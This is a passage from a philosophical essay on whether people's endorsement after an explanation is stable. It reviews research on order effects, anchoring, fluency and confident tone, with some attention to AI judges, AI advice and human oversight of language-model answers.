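Expertise gives little protection against order effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared professional philosophers with two other groups on pairs of cases like these and found order effects of similar size in all three. The order of the cases also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the same researchers made some participants wait before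 answering and encouraged them to consider variants of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the order effects, which were also no smaller among philosophers who reported having a settled opinion on the issue or being expert in it.

Joshua Greene argues that emotion explains why Push affects Switch but not the reverse. In his account, thinking about pushing someone to his death causes revulsion, which lingers and influences the judgement of Switch. A person who starts with Switch calmly counts lives, but she still feels revulsion when she gets to Push.

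Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann propose that the causal structure of the cases explains the order effect. In Switch, diverting the trolley separately saves five people and kills one. In Push, the one death is the means of saving the five, so the action, the death and the rescue form a single causal chain. Someone who starts with Push attends to the link between the action and the death, and then finds the same link in Switch. Someone who starts with Switch attends to the link between the action and the five lives, but in Push that link runs through the death.

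Wiegmann and Waldmann tested this with a case in which the agent pushes the five people off the track, and the trolley runs on and kills someone else. Pairing this case with Push produced no order effect, as their theory predicts. If lingering revulsion were the cause, the order should have mattered.

Mihailov and colleagues removed the emotion by replacing the people with teacups. In one case, a toy train is about to smash five cups, and the agent can divert it towards one cup. In the other, the agent can stop a toy truck by throwing a cup at it. When the researchers asked 311 people whether one should break one cup to save five, the order of the cases affected the answers, which is hard for the emotional explanation to account for. But this time, diverting the train seemed less acceptable after throwing a cup, and throwing a cup also seemed more acceptable after diverting the train. The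 causal explanation predicts only the first of these effects. When the researchers instead asked 333 people whether the agent had broken a household rule against breaking teacups, they found no order effect. They still regard their results as favouring the causal theory overall, but call the two-way effect a puzzle.

Similar effects appear in legal decisions, and the theories explain them no better. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) covers five studies in which 1,023 participants, nearly all of them laypeople, decided pairs of life-or-death cases. In every pair that showed an order effect, the verdict on one case stayed much the same while the verdict on the other depended on its position. This counts against the idea that people want to look consistent, which would pull both verdicts towards each other. Some verdicts moved away from the verdict on the previous case. The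 researchers also tested whether the earlier case draws attention to some feature of the later one, but the effect did not appear when they drew attention to that feature in other ways.

Courts have a special reason to worry about order effects, because they often follow their own precedents. If the order of two cases determines how a court decides the first of a long series, an accident of scheduling could affect its decisions for decades.

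### New reasons and mere shifts

Some order effects do not undermine the standard. Someone might approve of diverting the trolley because she thinks one should always save the most lives. She then reads about a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. She is horrified, and realises that her principle cannot be right as it stands. If she is now less sure about the trolley, she has learned of a reason she had overlooked. A good explanation would have included that reason from the start.

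The usual trolley experiment cannot separate this from a mere shift in response. One group judges Switch before reading Push and the other judges it afterwards, so the two groups have read different things when they judge it. A defender of the standard can say that the content differed, as it did when Herweg and colleagues gave their participants a reason to care about regret.

One could test this by letting everyone revise their answers after reading both cases. If Push contains a good reason against diverting the trolley, people who judged Switch first should lower their rating of Switch after reading Push, and the two groups' ratings should then match. If the ratings still differ, the order has affected people's verdicts even though both groups have the same information.

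The result on philosophers' principles comes close to passing this test. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the principles after the cases, when every philosopher had read the same ones, and the order of the cases still made a difference. Most of the philosophers probably knew these cases long before the experiment, so they are unlikely to have just learned a new reason from Push. The mock trial and Sarnoff's signals pass the test because everyone had seen the same evidence before the final judgement. These three results support premise 3 better than the more famous trolley ratings do.

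The explanations of the asymmetry also bear on this. If revulsion left over from Push lowers a person's rating of Switch, she has not acquired a reason for the lower rating, unless the feeling alerts her to something. The causal explanation is harder to classify. Anyone who reads Switch already knows that diverting the trolley kills a person, so reading Push first only makes her dwell on that death. An explanation given to readers could make them all dwell on both the death and the five lives saved, but it would have to present them in some order.

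Theories that equate a person's good with what she would want if she had full information face the same difficulty, because she would have to learn the facts in some order.

### Framing as a matter of which question comes first

Gold and List connect order to framing in a 2004 article in *Economics and Philosophy*. In their model, illustrated earlier by the hospital director's conflicting principles, a person considers propositions one at a time and follows her leaning on each unless her earlier decisions commit her otherwise. One proposition is the *target*, such as "the hospital should adopt this plan", and the rest are background propositions, which different descriptions bring to mind in different orders.

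Gold and List prove that the order can change her decision on the target if and only if her leanings contain two internally consistent sets of propositions, one that entails the target and one that entails its negation. They call such leanings *implicitly inconsistent*. Each set may be small, and one may contain only her leaning on the target itself.

To prove this, first suppose that two such sets exist. If she considers the members of the first set first, she will accept them all, because they are consistent with one another and she leans towards each. They entail the target, so she must then accept it. If she starts with the other set, she must reject the target for the same reason. Conversely, suppose that one order leads her to accept the target and another leads her to reject it. For each order, consider the set of leanings she followed in reaching that verdict, including her leaning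 on the target if that decided it. Each set is consistent, because she never followed a leaning that contradicted her earlier decisions. One set entails the target and the other entails its negation, so her leanings were implicitly inconsistent.

The trolley cases illustrate this well. Suppose that someone leans towards accepting three propositions:

- It is right to divert the trolley.
- It is wrong to push the man.
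- If it is wrong to push the man, it is wrong to divert the trolley.

The target is the claim that it is right to divert the trolley. One of the two sets is her leaning towards this claim. The other contains the claim that pushing is wrong and the claim linking the two cases, which together entail that diverting the trolley is also wrong. She can consistently hold any two of these three claims, but not all three.

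| Order in which she settles them | Right to divert? | Wrong to push? | Are the cases linked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert, push, link | Yes | Yes | No |
| Push, link, divert | No | Yes | Yes |
| Divert, link, push | Yes | No | Yes |

The top two rows match what people usually do. Those who start with Switch approve of diverting the trolley, disapprove of pushing, and can only conclude that the cases differ. Those who start with Push and then see a parallel disapprove of both. This would also explain how the order of cases could affect philosophers' principles, since accepting a principle that distinguishes the cases means denying the link between them. Few people seem to follow the bottom row, in which a person approves of pushing because she has approved of diverting the trolley. The theorem gives the conditions under which order can matter, but it does not explain why people avoid that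 path. Experiments have to establish which order people follow.

The theorem is partly encouraging for the standard, because if a person's leanings about a question are not implicitly inconsistent, no rearrangement of an explanation can change her answer by this route. If they are inconsistent, a careful explainer could look for the two conflicting sets and show them to her before she decides, although logic alone would not determine which leaning she should give up, as with the director's two principles.

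The model may exaggerate how much order matters, because it never lets a person reopen an earlier decision, as someone with second thoughts would. It may also miss some effects of order, because it assumes that her leanings stay fixed while she works through the propositions. The jurors in the mock trial seem to have rated the same evidence differently depending on when they read it. Someone whose leanings shift like that could reach different verdicts in different orders, even if her leanings were consistent at the start.

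### Judges of AI answers and debates

Developers often use one AI model to judge the answers of others, and these judges can show *position bias*, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of similar answers twice, swapping their positions the second time. It gave the same result both times in 65% of cases, and in most of the others it preferred whichever answer came first. GPT-4 is long out of date, and many of the comparisons between such similar answers must have been close, so the figure is a poor guide to how a current model would judge a good answer against a bad one.

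*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) places one strong piece of supporting evidence at each of four positions in turn, in an otherwise identical text, and asks a model how probable the claim is. It measures bias as the model's belief when the strong evidence comes first minus its average belief when the evidence comes later. This difference should be zero for a judge who follows Bayes' rule. The paper expresses belief in decibans, a logarithmic unit of odds. Adding ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten, so tripling the odds adds about 4.8 decibans. A second test checks whether two pieces of evidence together move the model's belief by the amount predicted from their separate effects.

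Researchers could use the same measure on people who judge debates between AI systems. Until they do, the mock trial is a reasonable stand-in, since it also has two sides and a judge who must weigh them. A judge who scores each speech as it arrives would probably favour whoever speaks last, while one who waits until the end to score might not. Legal systems differ on who speaks last. Qiao and Lagnado point out that the defence may address the court last in the UK, while in the US the prosecution typically gets a final rebuttal.

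In a debate, unlike in the mock trial, a rebuttal has to come after the argument it answers. The last speaker may win because speaking last is itself an advantage or because she exposed a flaw that nobody had time to address. Only the first is an order effect. To separate the two, the organisers could have both sides write each round of speeches without seeing the other's, so that either speech could come first, and then vary the order between judges.

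With an AI judge, the organisers can run the same model twice from a fresh start, once in each order. It will have no memory of the first run, so any systematic difference must come from the order. A human judge would remember the first reading, so the organisers have to compare different people instead. If two judges disagree about a particular debate, the organisers can't tell whether the order or some other difference between the judges was responsible.

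## Starting points, ease of reading and confident tone

Changing the order of two arguments changes which reason a person reads first, but other features of an explanation contain no reasons, such as the number it opens with, its length, and how sure the writer sounds. If one of these changed the hospital director's verdict, she could not defend the new verdict by citing a reason that the other version had made less prominent.

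In most experiments on these features, people guessed a quantity or rated how true a sentence seemed, often with no information beyond the sentence itself. They did not give a verdict after an explanation. An effect matters much less for the standard if it disappears once people have a proper explanation, a warning, or money at stake.

### The pull of the first figure

*Anchoring* is the tendency of later judgements to shift towards an initial figure or answer. In a typical experiment, people see a number from a wheel of fortune and then estimate something unrelated to it. Those who see a high number tend to give higher estimates.

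In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues retested 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples. To test anchoring, they gave people either a very low or a very high limit, both true, before asking for a guess.

| Question | Average guess after a low limit | Average guess after a high limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 3,200 (told "more than 100") | 26,700 (told "fewer than 50,000") | 2.42 |
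| Height of Mount Everest, in feet | 11,800 (more than 2,000) | 34,500 (less than 45,500) | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | 1.03 million (more than 200,000) | 3.00 million (fewer than 5 million) | 1.79 |
| San Francisco to New York, in miles | 2,850 (more than 1,500) | 3,990 (less than 6,000) | 1.17 |

The last column gives the gap between the two groups in standard deviations. All 36 samples showed a significant effect on every question. The same project found an effect of 0.60 for the disease problem, so on this measure anchoring was roughly two to four times as strong.

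But a true limit is also a hint, so this is another case of information leakage. Few people would describe a city of three million as having "more than 200,000" residents, so a listener can reasonably guess that Chicago has fewer than three million. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, but a smaller effect or none when the anchor was a random number. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, likewise found weaker anchoring when the anchor was less informative about the answer. Much of what psychologists call anchoring may therefore be people taking a hint, and an explanation can replace the hint with a plain statement.

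There are two main accounts of the rest. On the *insufficient adjustment* account, a person starts at the anchor and moves away from it until she reaches a value that seems plausible. Since a range of values seems plausible, she stops at the edge of that range nearest the anchor. On the *selective recall* account, which psychologists call selective accessibility, considering the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. Someone who wonders whether Chicago has five million residents thinks of its skyscrapers and crowded trains, and then bases her estimate on them.

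Neither account is well supported. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, consider selective recall already refuted by other researchers. They tested adjustment, the idea that people start from the anchor and move towards an answer but stop too soon. If people adjust gradually, hurrying them should leave their estimates closer to the anchor. It did not in any of four studies, which had 898 participants in total. In the first study, people's estimates of river lengths were 1,567 km longer on average after high anchors than after low ones, although the rivers were about equally long, and a time limit made no significant difference. The limit roughly halved the time people took, but they reported feeling hardly more rushed, so this was not a very severe test. The *Metastudy* found that mental load strengthened anchoring, and its results fit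 adjustment better than selective recall.

Under either account, an explanation should reduce anchoring. It can list the facts that selective recall would miss, and it can narrow the range of plausible values, so that stopping at the near edge causes less error. In line with this, people in the *Metastudy* who thought they knew more about a subject were less anchored. But no one in these experiments had an explanation of the quantity they were estimating.

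Warnings seem to be a poor substitute. *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005) reported that warnings and payment for accuracy had an effect when people came up with the starting figure themselves, as when someone thinks of nine months before guessing how long an elephant is pregnant, but not when the experimenter supplied it. Three replications with 657 people, described in Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, found no evidence that warnings helped with either kind of anchor. The evidence on payment is less clear. The meta-analysis links it to smaller effects, while the *Metastudy*, which varied payment directly, found little or no benefit. The *Metastudy* also found that debiasing reduced anchoring. A common debiasing method is to ask people for reasons why the anchor might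 be wrong, and a good explanation could supply those reasons.

The hospital director's task also differs from guessing the height of Everest, because no measurement would show her the right budget. Setting prison terms or damages is closer to her case. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarises a meta-analysis of 29 studies of such legal decisions, in which anchors moved people by 0.58 standard deviations compared with groups that saw none. If the director first reads about a proposal to move £10 million, £3 million may seem modest to her. Nobody has tested whether it still would after she had read a full account of what each sum would buy.

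### Explanations that open with the answer

An AI system's recommendation can also act as an anchor. The system can give it before or after the reasons without changing the content of its response.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, ran two experiments in which people acted as judges. In the first, 150 people in Spain considered three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed to the same verdict. An AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the last case its rating contradicted the witnesses. Some participants saw the rating before giving their own judgement and others afterwards. Wrong ratings made judgements less accurate, particularly when people saw the ratings first.

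The people who judged first had not yet seen the rating, so the two groups had different information. The system also gave no reasons. Still, everyone had the witness statements, which were enough to show that the rating was wrong. Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there reportedly disagree with it just 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend.

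Moving towards an adviser's answer is often sensible. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with an AI estimate. They gave the AI estimate a weight of about 0.5, so a pathologist who had said 40% and then saw 60% would end up near 50%. That is what she should do if she and the AI are equally reliable. It is harder to justify that the pathologists moved towards the AI estimate whether it would improve or worsen their own, and that they moved further under time pressure, which does not make the advice better.

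*Does AI Crowd Out Context?* comes closer to separating sensible weighting from neglect. Radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI prediction, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI system had not seen. An accurate prediction makes the image more informative, so the history should count for somewhat less. The history's contribution fell by about 2.6 times the amount the researchers calculated was justified. The drop was largest in cases where the history mattered most. The radiologists worked as hard as before, but they paid less attention to the history and stayed closer to the prediction.

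This is a more serious problem for the standard than a biased guess about Chicago, because the radiologists had access to the reasons they neglected. Suppose the director knows that two of her heart surgeons are about to retire, and the AI system's forecast leaves this out. If the explanation opens with a recommendation, she may never consider the retirements when judging it.

An obvious remedy is for her to form a view before seeing the recommendation. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* tested this with physicians who thought aloud while making diagnoses. Those who got AI advice after making an initial diagnosis were more accurate than those who got it together with the clinical information, and physicians without AI advice did worst. The physicians who judged first studied the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling good advice from bad. Both groups with advice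 had seen the case and the advice before their final diagnosis, so this is evidence that timing alone can change a final judgement. But one presentation was better than the other, so premise 2 fails here.

Other studies are less favourable to judging first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read scans with AI help. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reviews earlier experiments. One found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders. In others, experts who judged first made too little use of an AI system that was more accurate than they were.

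This is likely because judging first gives people their own answer as another starting point. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with their initial answer, people mostly kept it. They adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. A second person who judged the same cases without seeing the advice agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong.

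The AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and was right in about 21 of them and wrong in 13. People with advice were therefore right in about 18 of the 34 (0.34 × 21 + 0.80 × 13), compared with 21 for the second person. Always siding with the AI would also have given 21. Stubbornness does not explain the whole gap between 34% and 71%, because everyone in the first group had already got the case wrong and some of them were presumably less skilled. But the gap suggests that a person who commits to an answer early and then hears a correct explanation may reject a conclusion that she would have accepted if she had come to the case fresh.

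### Confirmation bias in scalable oversight

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. It starts from the judge's own belief, whereas anchoring starts from a figure or answer that someone else supplies. Anchoring doesn't require belief, since a number from a wheel of fortune can influence an estimate of a river's length even though nobody thinks the two are related. The two biases can also work in sequence, as when an AI system supplies an answer, the judge comes to believe it, and she then looks for support.

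*Confirmation bias*, which Gabriel Recchia and six colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, examines this sequence. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia's team reexamined the transcripts and found that, on tests of factual knowledge, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and did best when they sent none. They found the same pattern when the study was repeated with a stronger model.

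The researchers therefore suspect that people use a simpler strategy, answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest. This can beat both the person and the model working alone as long as each knows things the other doesn't, but it will stop working once the model knows everything the person knows. The transcripts don't prove that people do this, since people probably also talk longer about questions they find hard. On a second task, with stories the participants had no time to read in full, the number of messages made no difference.

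The team then ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer unaided, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. In the first, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model that got about 75% of them right. With its help, people got 69% right, significantly worse than the model alone. Another group first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, and got 73% right.

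Reading both arguments made people less deferential to the model. According to the extended version of *Confirmation bias*, talking to the model typically multiplied the odds people gave its answer by about three if they had read the arguments, and by about five if they had not. Those who had read them were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. These results are encouraging for the standard, because a two-sided explanation is a better explanation.

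In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4 was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 36 of the 48. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The list did not help, as people who had it got 73% right and people without it got 74%. Legal, medical and Lojban experts judged that only 39% of the list's suggestions about GPT-4's wrong answers would have led a layperson towards the truth.

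People were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research than before it, including the wrong answers. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer".

That remark is not unreasonable by itself. Suppose research finds a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and for no right ones. Then someone who is initially 75% confident in an answer and finds no contradiction should raise her confidence to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) ≈ 83%, even if the answer happens to be wrong. But her confidence should drop to zero when she does find one, so her average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%. In the experiment, it rose. Either people read too much into finding no contradiction, or what they found online about those 12 questions was misleading.

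Confidence in wrong answers also rose among the last 39 participants, even though they earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. The statement that GPT-4 was sometimes wrong, a warning of sorts, didn't prevent the rise either.

The researchers also recruited ten people who did the research without any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58%. The scores of those who saw the answers clustered around GPT-4's own score of 75%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but GPT-4 seems to have changed many individual answers without changing how often people were right on average.

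These results show that inviting people to check an explanation is a weak safeguard when they have already read the conclusion. They don't show what people endorse after the best available explanation, because GPT-4 argued for only one side and a quarter of its arguments led to false conclusions.

### Why easy reading feels true

*Fluency* is the ease with which a person reads or understands something. The usual account is that people notice this ease but not its source. Ease is a fair sign of truth in everyday life, because familiar things are easy to process and people hear true statements more often than any particular false one. It misleads them when it comes from something unrelated to truth, such as a clear typeface. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements like "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard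 to read against the background. People were more likely to judge the easy-to-read statements true.

Someone who doesn't know where Osorno is has little else to go on, and an explanation could tell her. Repetition is more worrying, because it works even on people who know the answer. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, had people read false statements, such as one that called the pleated skirt worn by Scots a "sari". People later rated statements they had already seen as truer than new ones, even when a separate test showed that they knew the correct answer. In other experiments, warnings reduced the effect without removing it, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce it. Asking people to judge whether a statement is true when they first read it does seem to work, at least for those with the relevant knowledge. They then consult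 what they know before the statement has become familiar.

Repetition has a modest effect on ratings of truth, and people who know what a sari is do not generally come to believe that Scots wear them. So repetition could tip a close verdict but would rarely overturn a firm one. In a long explanation, though, it is easy to overlook. The hospital's AI system could mention the lives saved in stroke care in its summary, main text and conclusion, and the deaths in heart surgery only once, without leaving anything out.

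In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) described psychological findings to people and followed each with either a good explanation or a bad one that merely restated the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans or brain regions in a way that added nothing to the logic. Laypeople and students taking a neuroscience course found the bad explanations considerably more satisfying when they included the irrelevant neuroscience, but experts did not.

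A 2015 follow-up by some of the same researchers found that people were also more satisfied with longer explanations, and that length and neuroscience had separate effects. When people compared a good explanation with a bad one, they usually picked the good one, unless only the bad one contained neuroscience.

A defender of the standard can accept all of this, because an explanation that restates the finding and adds a brain region is not the best available one, so what people say after reading it does not count. It is harder to say who would notice the flaw. The director relies on the AI system because she lacks expertise, and the experiments suggest that laypeople and beginners are the ones who mistake irrelevant detail for explanation.

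### Length and confidence in AI explanations

Language models easily produce long, confident prose. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, asked people to read a model's explanations and judge how likely its answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

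The same researchers then changed the wording so that the explanations sounded unsure when the model's internal confidence was low. People became better at judging how reliable the answers were and at telling right ones from wrong ones. The tone now indicated how likely an answer was to be correct, which a tone that is always confident cannot do.

Showing an AI system's uncertainty can also lead people to reject correct advice. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, a randomised trial, pharmacists checked whether filled prescriptions contained the right medication. They were more likely to reject a correctly filled prescription when the AI recommended accepting it and showed its uncertainty than when it gave only the recommendation or when they worked without AI.

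Explanations may also fail to improve even experts' decisions. In one of the datasets Berger and colleagues analysed, dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with AI advice, and adding an explanation made them no more accurate.

In all these experiments, people estimated whether an answer was correct. Trusting a source is different from endorsing a plan, but the two are hard to separate for someone in the director's position. She cannot check the forecast, so her verdict on the plan depends heavily on how much she believes the forecast.

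### Whether the clearest explanation is the best one

A good reply to much of this section is that clarity is a merit, and that the best explanation may simply be the clearest. A reader who struggles with the sentences has less attention left for the reasons in them. If the director endorses the plan after a lucid explanation and rejects it after a tangled one, the natural conclusion is that she understood it only after the lucid one. In that case the two presentations were not equally good, so premise 2 is false of them, and the verdict that counts is her endorsement.

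The reply works when clarity produces understanding, which can be tested. After the director reads an explanation, someone can ask her how many heart patients would be worse off under the plan, what the forecast assumes, and what would change if the forecast were wrong. If a plainer layout or a shorter sentence improves her answers, it has made the explanation better. A third mention of the stroke patients, a picture of a brain or a more assured tone will probably raise her approval without improving her answers, and then the reply gives no reason to prefer the version that contains it. This test matters more if developers train an AI system on people's approval, because approval alone doesn't show whether an explanation improved their understanding.

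But two explanations could both pass the test and still not be equally easy to read. The case for the hospital plan is simply that faster scans save stroke patients. The case against it involves staffing ratios, rare complications and a forecast that could be wrong in several ways. A skilled writer can make both cases as clear as their content allows, but the first will still be easier to follow unless it is deliberately written badly. If the director takes ease of reading as a sign of truth, even the clearest explanation will bias them towards the simpler argument.

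## Whether any one presentation has special authority

A coat that looks black under a street lamp and navy in daylight is navy. People trust the daylight impression more because they judge colours by how things look in good light. Norlin (1995) describes how philosophers have tried to extend this idea to value. On the standard account of colour, a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. By analogy, something is good for a person if it would look good to her under certain conditions, including being well informed.

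Premise 4 is the claim that no presentation has the kind of authority that daylight has for judging colors. Suppose the hospital director would endorse the budget plan after one good explanation and reject it after another equally good one. If premise 4 is true, neither verdict has priority over the other. A defender of the standard could accept that the director's verdict shifts and still get a unique answer by showing that one presentation has more authority than the rest.

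### Representing the facts vividly

The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive a process he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. In this process, which needs no therapist, a person confronts her desire with the relevant facts by repeatedly calling them to mind, at an appropriate time and "in an ideally vivid way".

The idea is appealing because people often know a fact without having taken it in. A smoker may know the statistics on lung disease but never have thought about what it is like to climb stairs with it. Vividness might also weaken some framing effects. If the director pictures 1,000 heart patients, of whom 945 go home and 55 die, she has both groups in mind, so whether the text gives the number of survivors or deaths should matter less.

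The director can't picture 1,000 people. According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Brandt conceded that nobody can get everything "adequately, or even equally, before the mind at the same time" and advised people to get as close as they could. In practice she would imagine a handful of patients one after another, so the order would matter again.

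Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, raised a deeper objection, which would apply even to someone with an unlimited imagination. A person's desires may respond differently to the same facts depending on the medium that conveys them. The director could learn about an understaffed ward from a film, a chart or a page of good prose. Even if each conveyed the same facts as vividly as its medium allows, what she wanted afterwards might depend on which one she was given. Brandt's definition requires vividness but does not specify a medium, so it may not settle what she would want.

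The philosopher Allan Gibbard worried that vividness can also distort. A man who needs heart surgery might watch a detailed film of a surgeon opening a chest, then refuse the operation, although it would probably give him another ten years. Nothing in the film was false, and he now knows more about surgery. Most people would say that the film had misled him by making an hour under anaesthetic seem larger than ten years of life. But that judgement relies on a sense of proportion that doesn't come from vividness, so vividness cannot be the only thing that gives a presentation authority.

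Repetition raises a similar problem, because dwelling on the unpleasant side of almost anything might eventually wear away the desire for it. Brandt replied that a desire is irrational only if repetition "would actually diminish it". *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* rejects this reply because "would actually" still describes an imaginary situation. That objection seems too quick, since a dropped wine glass would break even though one can conceive of it bouncing, and psychologists could find out which desires really do fade. But Brandt's reply still doesn't help to select a presentation, because the effect on the director's desires depends on which facts she dwells on and in what form.

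### Learning everything in the end

Perhaps nobody needs to choose between the film, the chart and the prose. If the director could go through all of them and everything else relevant to the plan, it might not matter where she started.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that any one presentation has special authority. He criticises the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of her would value, usually a version with full information. He argues that two such versions could learn the same things in different orders and end up with very different values. The same thing often happens in ordinary life. In his example, someone meets a woman who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, follows her to Delaware, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met somebody else first, he might still have read Seneca, but as a different sort of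 reader.

The order of experiences makes no difference to someone who only updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. But an experience that changes what a person cares about can also change how she responds to the next one. Suppose the hospital director spends a month on the stroke ward and a month on the heart ward. If she starts with the stroke patients, she may come to think medicine is about reaching as many people as possible in time, and see the heart ward in that light. If she starts with the heart patients, she may decide that a hospital's first duty is to the people it has already operated on. She sees the same things in either order, but she may end up with different priorities.

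Carlsmith allows that all the routes might lead to roughly the same views. Nobody has shown that they do, and there is a reason to doubt it. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, defends G. E. Moore's claim that two people could agree on every empirical fact and still disagree morally, for example about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. If facts alone don't settle such questions, learning the remaining facts won't settle them either, and a person's answer could well depend on what they happened to learn first.

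There is also some doubt that anyone could be fully informed in the relevant sense. In a 1994 paper that *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs step by step, David Sobel considered an adviser who must judge which of several possible lives would be best for a person. Some of the information she needs may be available only to someone who has lived those lives. If she lives them one after another, the earlier lives change what the later ones are like for her. If she forgets each life before starting the next, the judgements she makes at different times may conflict. *Against utilitarianism* replies that Sobel demands a judge who never errs, which no moral theory could supply. That reply is fair if we only want a rough guide to a person's good. It helps less with premise 4, because when two of the adviser's judgements conflict, we still need to know which one is wrong.

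Connie Rosati made a related argument in the paper that Norlin reviewed. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with one of resolute obtuseness, an adviser would have to appreciate both from the inside. She would need to be so changeable that she might have no personality of her own with which to prefer either. Norlin was not persuaded that such an adviser is impossible, and suggested that "full information" could mean everything the person herself is capable of knowing. That definition suits endorsement after explanation, which concerns a person with an ordinary memory. But such a person can't keep everything in mind at once, so the order of presentation is more likely to affect her.

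Carlsmith also asks what should go into this complete education. A novel might contain no falsehoods or errors of logic and still regularly turn its readers into egoists. An altruist who learned that it would do this to her would call the book brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes. If an independent truth about egoism existed, it would determine which description was correct. Without one, it is hard to say what distinguishes insight from what Carlsmith calls "mind-hacking".

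One test he discusses is whether the method of persuasion would have worked with any content. An orator who could convince people of anything is not a source of insight. A confident tone or a third mention of the stroke patients would fail this test, because either could raise approval of a bad plan as easily as a good one. The test is incomplete, though, since people become attached to their home town in much the same way whichever town it is, and few of us regard that as brainwashing. The novel passes because it works only through its particular content, yet the altruist's worry about it remains.

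A version of the test also applies to the hospital table. Suppose the hospital had already adopted the plan and somebody proposed undoing it. Stroke deaths would rise from 70 to 100, or 43%, and heart-surgery deaths would fall from 55 to 40, or 27%. Someone who compares percentage changes in deaths would therefore reject the plan, but would also reject undoing it once it was in place. Percentage changes in survivors favour the plan in both cases. If the director rejected the plan because of the percentage changes in deaths, we have a principled reason to discount her rejection. If she rejected it because she believes the hospital must never make heart surgery deadlier, her rejection passes the test, since that principle gives her no reason to object to undoing the plan.

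### All the descriptions together

A presentation that shows both rows of the table has an obvious claim to authority over one that shows a single row, because someone who has seen both can understand how the plan looks to someone who has seen only one, but not the reverse. Benjamin and colleagues relied on a similar idea in their retirement experiment. They gave priority to what students chose after they understood how the formats matched and had thought about the conflict, rather than to what they chose in any single format.

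Many economists would add that such a procedure uncovers what the person wanted all along. In *behavioural welfare economics*, the branch of economics that uses findings about human error to recommend policy, analysts often assume that people have consistent *latent preferences*, which they would act on if not for inattention, missing information, limited reasoning and weak self-control. On this assumption, a policy can make people better off "as judged by themselves", in Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's phrase, even if it goes against what they chose.

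If latent preferences exist, premise 4 is probably false, because whichever presentation reveals them has special authority. Robert Sugden, whose warning about an inner rational being appeared in Irving and Askell's paper, thinks economists have not shown that latent preferences exist. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) tests the idea of latent preferences on Savage's change of mind about the Allais choices, which looks like an ideal example of a person discovering his own mistake.

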